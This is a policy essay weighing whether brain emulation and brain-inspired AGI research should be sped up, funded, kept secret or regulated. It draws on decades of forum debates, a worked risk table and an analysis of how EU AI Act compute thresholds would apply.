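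Benson-Tilsen quotes a neuroscientist at Flourish as wanting to collect brain data at several scales, from the very small upwards. If the company gets a much better learning method from such data, that will be strong evidence that brain research can speed up AGI. It will also make emulation research less dangerous, because an AI company will already have the algorithm that an emulation project might have leaked.

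## Should brain simulation projects be restricted or encouraged?

When Flourish raised its $500 million, the question of whether brain simulation research should go faster or slower was 32 years old and still unsettled. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) wanted emulation to go faster. After nine years in AI research, he suspected that designing intelligence from scratch was one of the hardest problems people faced. If so, computers would match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program a mind, and copying a brain might work first.

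Hanson expected emulations to cause a political crisis over jobs. Suppose an emulated contract lawyer has no strong feelings about having copies, but agrees to one whenever she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. As long as wages are high enough for that, she keeps agreeing, and lenders pay for the hardware in return for part of the copies' earnings. Wages for contract lawyers soon fall to the lowest that she or anyone like her will accept. There are now more contract lawyers, many of them copies of her, and many of those who worked in the field before have lost their jobs.

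He still opposed a ban. Without a world government or strong treaties, some country would eventually go ahead, and people might copy emulations secretly even where it was illegal. Emulations should also greatly increase total wealth, even as wages fall, and a ban would give up that gain.

Whether a person gains from emulation depends on what she owns. A biological lawyer might earn $60,000 a year from work and $20,000 from shares. If emulation cut her wages to $10,000 and quadrupled her income from shares, her total income would rise from $80,000 to $90,000. A colleague with the same job and no shares would drop from $60,000 to $10,000. Hanson advised people to diversify their wealth in advance, and suggested letting them exchange part of their future wages for shares in funds.

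If politicians had to act, Hanson wanted them to tax emulations and copies and compensate the people made worse off. The tax could be fairly light. If ten million people each lose $50,000 a year, compensating them costs $500 billion, or $500 for each of a billion copies. Hanson noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also warned against taxing emulations especially heavily, segregating them or treating them as property, because people rarely revolt against a society that includes them. He admitted that political systems often fail to find deals that benefit everyone.

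He argued that if politicians delayed emulation, computers would keep improving in the meantime, making the eventual change more sudden and more unequal and increasing the risk of war.

Most of Hanson's reasons for developing brain emulation quickly apply only if it arrives before engineered AI. He didn't consider that a push for emulation might help someone else build AGI first, and he expected the era of emulations to end once human-level AI became affordable. His doubt about national bans holds up better, because a single country that refuses to join can defeat a ban.

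### The LessWrong exchange of 2010

By 2010 the main argument for developing brain emulation quickly was safety. A LessWrong post urged people who worried about AI to work on emulation before Friendly AI, because it looked simpler and the world already had plenty of fairly sane minds to copy. It compared two worlds. In one, the best scientists build an AI they believe is Friendly, give it the best psychiatric evaluation they can, and connect it to the internet. In the other, they upload 1,000 engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people.

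The author thought the world with uploads could survive more kinds of mistake, because decent uploads could restrain a few bad ones. Ordinary people would also understand the danger of uploading a sociopath much better than the danger of a badly specified goal, so they would be more likely to notice missing safeguards.

The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, the two institutes most concerned with AI risk, didn't adopt the plan. But Yudkowsky replied that both wished, at least wistfully, that uploads would come first. Shulman said much the same, adding that further analysis could easily change the answer.

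Shulman doubted that speeding up emulation was the best use of money meant to prevent human extinction. The theory needed for safe AI might take a long time no matter how much people later spent on it, while laws and institutions for emulations might be easier to speed up. Better scanning might mainly produce earlier and more brain-like AI, a possibility he credited to Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind that year. Many people will prepare anyway for a technology they can see coming, so charities might do more good by working on dangers that arrive with less warning.

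Another reader argued that an extra dollar would do more for Friendly AI than for emulation, because quite a few people already worked on emulation and very few on Friendly AI. That was a reasonable guess, but nobody in the thread counted how many people worked on each, and emulation was still a small field fifteen years later.

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor, doubted that uploads would help much. He argued that work on uploads wouldn't slow down other people's AI projects, and that uploaded people would need the same theory of Friendly AI as biological people. They might find that theory faster, but they might also build a dangerous AI faster.

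One reply was that emulations could establish a single world authority, which would hold back AI while the emulations spent billions of subjective years on the theory. This is a more ambitious version of the lead-time argument. It works as a reply to Nesov only if the authority already exists, and creating one would itself be dangerous.

A sarcastic commenter imagined a team that took every warning so seriously that it could never simulate anything. It starts with a lobster, then worries that the lobster might become superintelligent. It switches to human brains, then worries that an error in its neuron model might produce a sociopath. Finally it tries one brain region at a time, and worries that a region might take off by itself.

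The joke is fair to the extent that a simulated lobster is about as dangerous as a real one. But a worry about single brain regions is also central to the partial-emulation argument, which is harder to dismiss.

### Would emulation come too late to matter?

Some people thought the whole discussion was a waste of time. In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tim Tyler argued that engineers would build intelligent machines in other ways long before they could copy a brain, and that few people would then care about copying one. Engineers knew from nature that flight was possible, but they didn't learn to fly by scanning birds. Tyler had no objection to taking hints from the brain.

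Supporters of emulation often compare it to moving a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. Tyler replied that emulation saves work only when the program is complicated and the emulator is simple. He thought most of the brain's complexity came from its small parts and its environment, so the emulator would be the hard part. The worm *C. elegans* fits his description, because its neurons have been much harder to model than its wiring was to map.

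He also saw little commercial reason to build an emulation. The organisations best placed to develop intelligent machines, such as search companies, hedge funds and intelligence agencies, would want enormous systems with superhuman abilities, and a scanned human would be too limited. Nobody would buy an emulation to clean toilets either, because it would have human ambitions. And since emulation didn't work yet, it had no applications to attract funding during development.

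That last point conflicts with the fear of partial emulations. If half-finished emulations are useless, companies won't pay for them, and other people have little reason to fear them. Flourish's investors evidently expect part of what the brain does to be worth a lot of money. But they are betting on taking hints from the brain, which Tyler considered reasonable, so the company isn't evidence against his main claim.

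Tyler's forecast that emulation will come late looks right so far. This gives safety-minded funders a reason to spend their money elsewhere, but it isn't a reason to restrict emulation. Tyler didn't propose restrictions, although he thought human minds were too angry and aggressive for emulation to be a safe route.

### Was Blue Brain ever the target?

In these arguments, people who discussed emulation mainly cited Blue Brain as an example, since it was the best-known attempt to simulate brain tissue. Its critics mostly doubted that it would work. In one early exchange, which did not address whether the project might kill anyone, Yudkowsky complained that artificial neurons resemble real ones about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot. A reader defended Blue Brain as a useful project that checked its model against living tissue, but agreed that engineered AI would probably come first.

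People questioned the much smaller worm projects more directly. In *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience*, David Dalrymple, writing as davidad (2012), presented his plan to upload worms. A reader asked how such projects would affect the chance of a good or bad outcome from advanced technology. Dalrymple said he wasn't worried. He valued technological progress for its own sake and didn't believe that a superintelligence would stick to a pointless goal such as making paperclips.

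Dalrymple also reported that Yudkowsky had approved the project as "just cool science, at least for now", and joked that people worried about AI should try to persuade Goertzel instead. He later marked the comment as no longer endorsed.

Yudkowsky's approval was about the closest thing to a safety review that either worm project received. It was one person's opinion, reported second-hand, though probably correct for a worm. Muehlhauser also thought that Dalrymple's work, if it succeeded, could give a rough upper bound on the computing power that emulation needs, which would help people decide which technologies to speed up.

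The discussion also showed that people can disagree about research policy even when they agree about the technology. Wei Dai, another contributor, asked whether Dalrymple was really indifferent between a future full of happiness and one full of people struggling to survive, if both had similar technology. Dalrymple answered that progress was easier to define than pleasure or suffering, and that it usually reduced suffering in the long term anyway. Someone who values progress for its own sake will want much stronger evidence of danger before slowing research than someone who values it only for its effects on people.

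### The OpenWorm dispute

The longest early argument over a particular project was about OpenWorm, in a May 2014 forum thread called *OpenWorm and differential technological development*. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) defines this policy as speeding up technologies that improve safety while reducing the development of dangerous ones, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

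John Maxwell, who started the thread, had pledged $250 to OpenWorm's crowdfunding campaign, which had 11 hours left. Hanson had convinced him that better cell models should arrive before faster computers. Maxwell wondered whether to give more based on one blog post, then added that funding OpenWorm might be a bad idea.

Stephen Larson, the project's coordinator, replied that better cell models could help doctors repair tissue and diagnose disease, regardless of their effect on emulation. He also defended publishing everything. He argued that somebody would probably do this work eventually, and that if the public didn't fund it, a private owner might keep the results to itself. He wanted power spread widely to protect against tyranny.

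Maxwell answered that the medical benefits were small compared with the effects of a technology that could transform society. He feared a very intelligent AI that borrowed from the brain without copying any particular person, and preferred progress in more mathematical kinds of AI. Larson's protection against tyranny doesn't help with that danger, because an AI with bad goals is dangerous whoever owns it.

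Another participant thought Maxwell had taken his fears from films. This participant argued that cell simulation would lead to gradual change, since a rough copy of one person, running slowly and at great expense, would be far less capable than humanity as a whole. Starting early would make sudden change even less likely, because the first simulations would have to run on weaker computers. The participant added that engineers can't build an AI that recognises suffering until somebody understands what suffering is, which would require neurobiology.

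Maxwell wasn't sure that gradual change would be enough. He compared brain-inspired AI to a pistol that fires tactical nuclear weapons and has a one-in-six chance of firing in a random direction. People could acquire such a weapon gradually and still be unable to control it. The sceptic replied that nobody can predict or control future generations of people either.

The sceptic was right about the worm, since twelve years later OpenWorm has produced neither an emulated worm nor any sign of a dangerous AI. But this is weak evidence about projects that get further, and Maxwell was never worried about the worm. The sceptic also assumed that the simulation had to be a rough copy of a whole person, whereas brain-inspired AGI could leave out most of what makes such a copy slow and expensive.

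Muehlhauser said that strategic research existed to answer questions like Maxwell's. Another commenter was nervous about favouring emulation, because it could speed up other AI through shared technology and greater interest in the subject. This commenter had no clear opinion on the answer, but thought that if the question was that hard, donors could probably find something else to fund whose benefits clearly outweighed its risks.

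That is good advice for a donor with many choices, but it doesn't help a neuroscientist who has already chosen to study worms or a government deciding whether to fund her.

### Bostrom's conclusion and the "shred" post

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published later in 2014, gave the most careful answer to the question up to then. He compared developing emulation first, which would mean one transition to emulation and another to AI, with going directly to AI. He found it very unclear which order was safer overall, and concluded that emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about how humanity would handle AI without it. He also thought the possibility that promoting emulation would produce brain-inspired AGI was a significant reason not to promote it.

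This is an argument against promoting emulation, not for banning it. Restraint has usually meant refusing to fund research or speed it up. Bostrom's case against promoting emulation is weaker now that engineered AI is messy too, but emulation is still a long way off, which also weakens the case for promoting it.

The 2015 forum post *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation* questioned whether emulation was a coherent goal for policy. It doesn't propose stopping the research, despite its title. It predicts that altered emulations would quickly replace faithful ones, partly because of what employers would do to them.

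Suppose a firm runs an emulated accountant. It can change the number of receptors on her simulated cells until she loves accounting, then connect her directly to a database. The firm would prefer a worker it had no ethical obligations to, so it also has a reason to remove whatever makes her a person.

If this is right, a government that funded emulation because emulated people would have human values would also need laws about editing them. It would need these laws early because, according to the post, changes would be easy and experiments cheap. The laws would be hard to enforce, but they would restrict what firms do to emulated minds without stopping neuroscientists from modelling worm brains.

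The post also points out that researchers move between teams that try to match real tissue and teams that want only a method that computes well, and that each kind of team reads what the other publishes. Funders therefore can't control where the researchers they support will work in five years, even though they can decide what a grant pays for.

### What organisations have recommended since

The charity 80,000 Hours published Benjamin Hilton's profile of whole brain emulation in September 2022. It favoured research on how to govern emulation and was cautious about speeding up its development. The charity shared the 2011 workshop's worries about speed and spillover.

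It also gave a reason for optimism. Researchers will probably emulate simple animals such as worms before people, which would warn society and give it time to prepare. Nobody has emulated a worm yet, so that warning hasn't come. But it would come only from emulation projects, and a company looking for a useful algorithm could succeed without ever completing a worm emulation.

Research on governing brain emulation avoids the main disagreement because it teaches AI developers nothing about how brains learn. Laws on copying, owning and editing emulations would be useful if the technology arrived. But the work may be wasted, because today's legal proposals will probably be outdated if emulation arrives in the 2060s, after other AGI.

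The Foresight Institute has been more enthusiastic. It says emulation and brain-computer interfaces are becoming "increasingly crucial" to AI safety as AI advances. In May 2024, it brought 60 experts to Berkeley for a two-day workshop chaired by Anders Sandberg and the institute's director, Allison Duettmann.

The Institute's argument relies on urgency. If engineered AI improves faster, people might want a trustworthy emulation more to help them with it, but they are also less likely to have one in time. Brain-computer interfaces could arrive earlier because they don't require copying a whole brain.

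Carboncopies argues for working on emulation now as a hedge for the next decade. If companies can't reach AGI affordably by making their current systems larger, progress may depend on new insights, which "may very well have to come from the human brain".

This is a good reason for someone who wants AGI to arrive whatever happens, but it counts against the research for someone who wants to reduce risk. If engineered AI stalls, the world gets more time to work on safety, and insights from brain research could cut that time short. Benson-Tilsen starts from the same possibility and argues against emulation research.

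### Comparing the options

In a later forum discussion, one participant distinguished whether emulation should come first from whether it could. It might come first by default, come first only with a push, or be very unlikely to come first even with one. The participant expected the last of these, and so spent little time on whether it would be good for emulation to come first. The evidence on worms and brain maps supports that forecast. But even if funding for brain research can't make emulation come first, it can still affect how soon brain-inspired AGI arrives and how safe it is.

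Some invented numbers illustrate how much is at stake. Suppose that, if no one intervenes, engineered AI has a 90% chance of being the first AGI, brain-inspired AGI 9% and emulation 1%. Suppose also, as in the earlier examples, that the risk of catastrophe is 30% with engineered AI, 40% with brain-inspired AGI and 23.5% with emulation. The table shows what might happen if a funder spent heavily in different ways.

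| Option | Engineered AI first | Brain-inspired AGI first | Emulation first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the field alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | 30.8% |
| Fund emulation and publish everything | 86% | 12% | 2% | 31.1% |
| Fund emulation and keep it secret | 88% | 10% | 2% | 30.9% |
| Fund only scanning, which lowers the risk from brain-inspired AGI to 38% | 89% | 10% | 1% | 30.7% |

The totals for the best and worst options in the table differ by about a third of a percentage point. If the same money instead lowered the risk from engineered AI from 30% to 29%, the total would fall by 0.9 points, nearly three times as much. So a donor who can reduce that risk directly should usually do so, as the nervous commenter in the OpenWorm thread suspected.

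The result changes if Flourish or a similar company has a serious chance of building AGI first. Suppose engineered AI would come first half the time and brain-inspired AGI 49% of the time. The same scanning programme, with the same small shift towards brain-inspired AGI, would then lower the total risk by 0.9 points. This would make it as valuable as the work on engineered AI in the earlier case, because the safety gain would apply to about half of all outcomes.

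Funding only scanning makes sense if scanning improves safety, which on Byrnes's argument depends on which parts of the brain researchers use the maps to study. The policy doesn't specify those parts, so a funder would do better to pay for maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, along with the experiments needed to interpret them.

Secrecy helps in the table, but it gets harder to maintain as a project grows. Suppose a project employs 100 people, and each has a 1% chance per year of taking the crucial method to another employer. The chance that nobody does so in five years is

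0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If ten people knew the method, it would be about 61%, but ten people probably couldn't finish an emulation. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the work, and a secret project that succeeded would have the power that Larson worried about. Secrecy makes the most sense for a small, clearly dangerous finding, such as an efficient learning rule, which a lab could hold back while publishing its maps.

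Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured openness for emulation, as long as people can secure their computers. Larson's argument for openness also works well for a worm's brain, since a private owner of the data would gain little power and the public would lose a useful tool. But when nobody knows how dangerous a result is, delay is safer, because a laboratory can still release a method after waiting a year but can't undo its publication.

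Leaving the field alone costs the least and would avoid most of these mistakes, but it wouldn't stop the research. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working on emulation, so a charity that paid for 50 more would enlarge the field by more than a tenth. A charity that withheld funding would hardly affect a company like Flourish. Safety-minded funders therefore have much more influence over whether emulation and brain mapping grow than over whether such a company builds brain-inspired AGI. Only a law could do much to restrain the company.

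### Would current law reach a small project?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models partly by how much computation their training used. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and imposes extra duties on the developer. Illinois SB 315 also uses thresholds based on training compute or revenue. Compute thresholds suit engineered AI because the most capable models have usually needed the most computing power. No court or regulator has decided what these thresholds would mean for a brain-inspired project, so any answer is an inference.

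Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a brain-like AGI. At 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a card running for a year performs

10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²¹ calculations

which is about one three-thousandth of the European threshold. Even with 1,000 cards, a team could train for three years without reaching it. If Byrnes is anywhere near right, the law's main test would miss the kind of AGI that he considers most dangerous.

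A revenue threshold would probably miss it too. Investment isn't revenue, so a company could raise $500 million and spend years on research without selling anything. The law would cover the company only after it had a successful product, and Byrnes expects a promising method to become superhuman within about two years.

A compute threshold would catch a brute-force simulation more easily. Suppose a team built a generic human brain from simple model neurons and raised it through a simulated childhood of 20 years. At the earlier estimate of 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, that would take about 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is above the threshold if regulators count the childhood as training.

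An emulation of an adult is the oddest case because, as Tyler points out, it has already been trained. A scanned accountant learned accounting in a biological brain, so her training might count as no computation at all. Regulators could count the computing used to fit the model to her scan, but that has little to do with how much she knows.

The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if it is capable enough. Capability is a better test for brain-inspired AGI, but the Commission can only apply it to systems it knows about. The Act exempts models that researchers develop and use only for science, which would probably have covered Blue Brain. It also mostly does not apply to research and testing before a product goes on the market. A small team could therefore build a dangerous system and run it privately before these rules led anyone outside the team to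 examine it.
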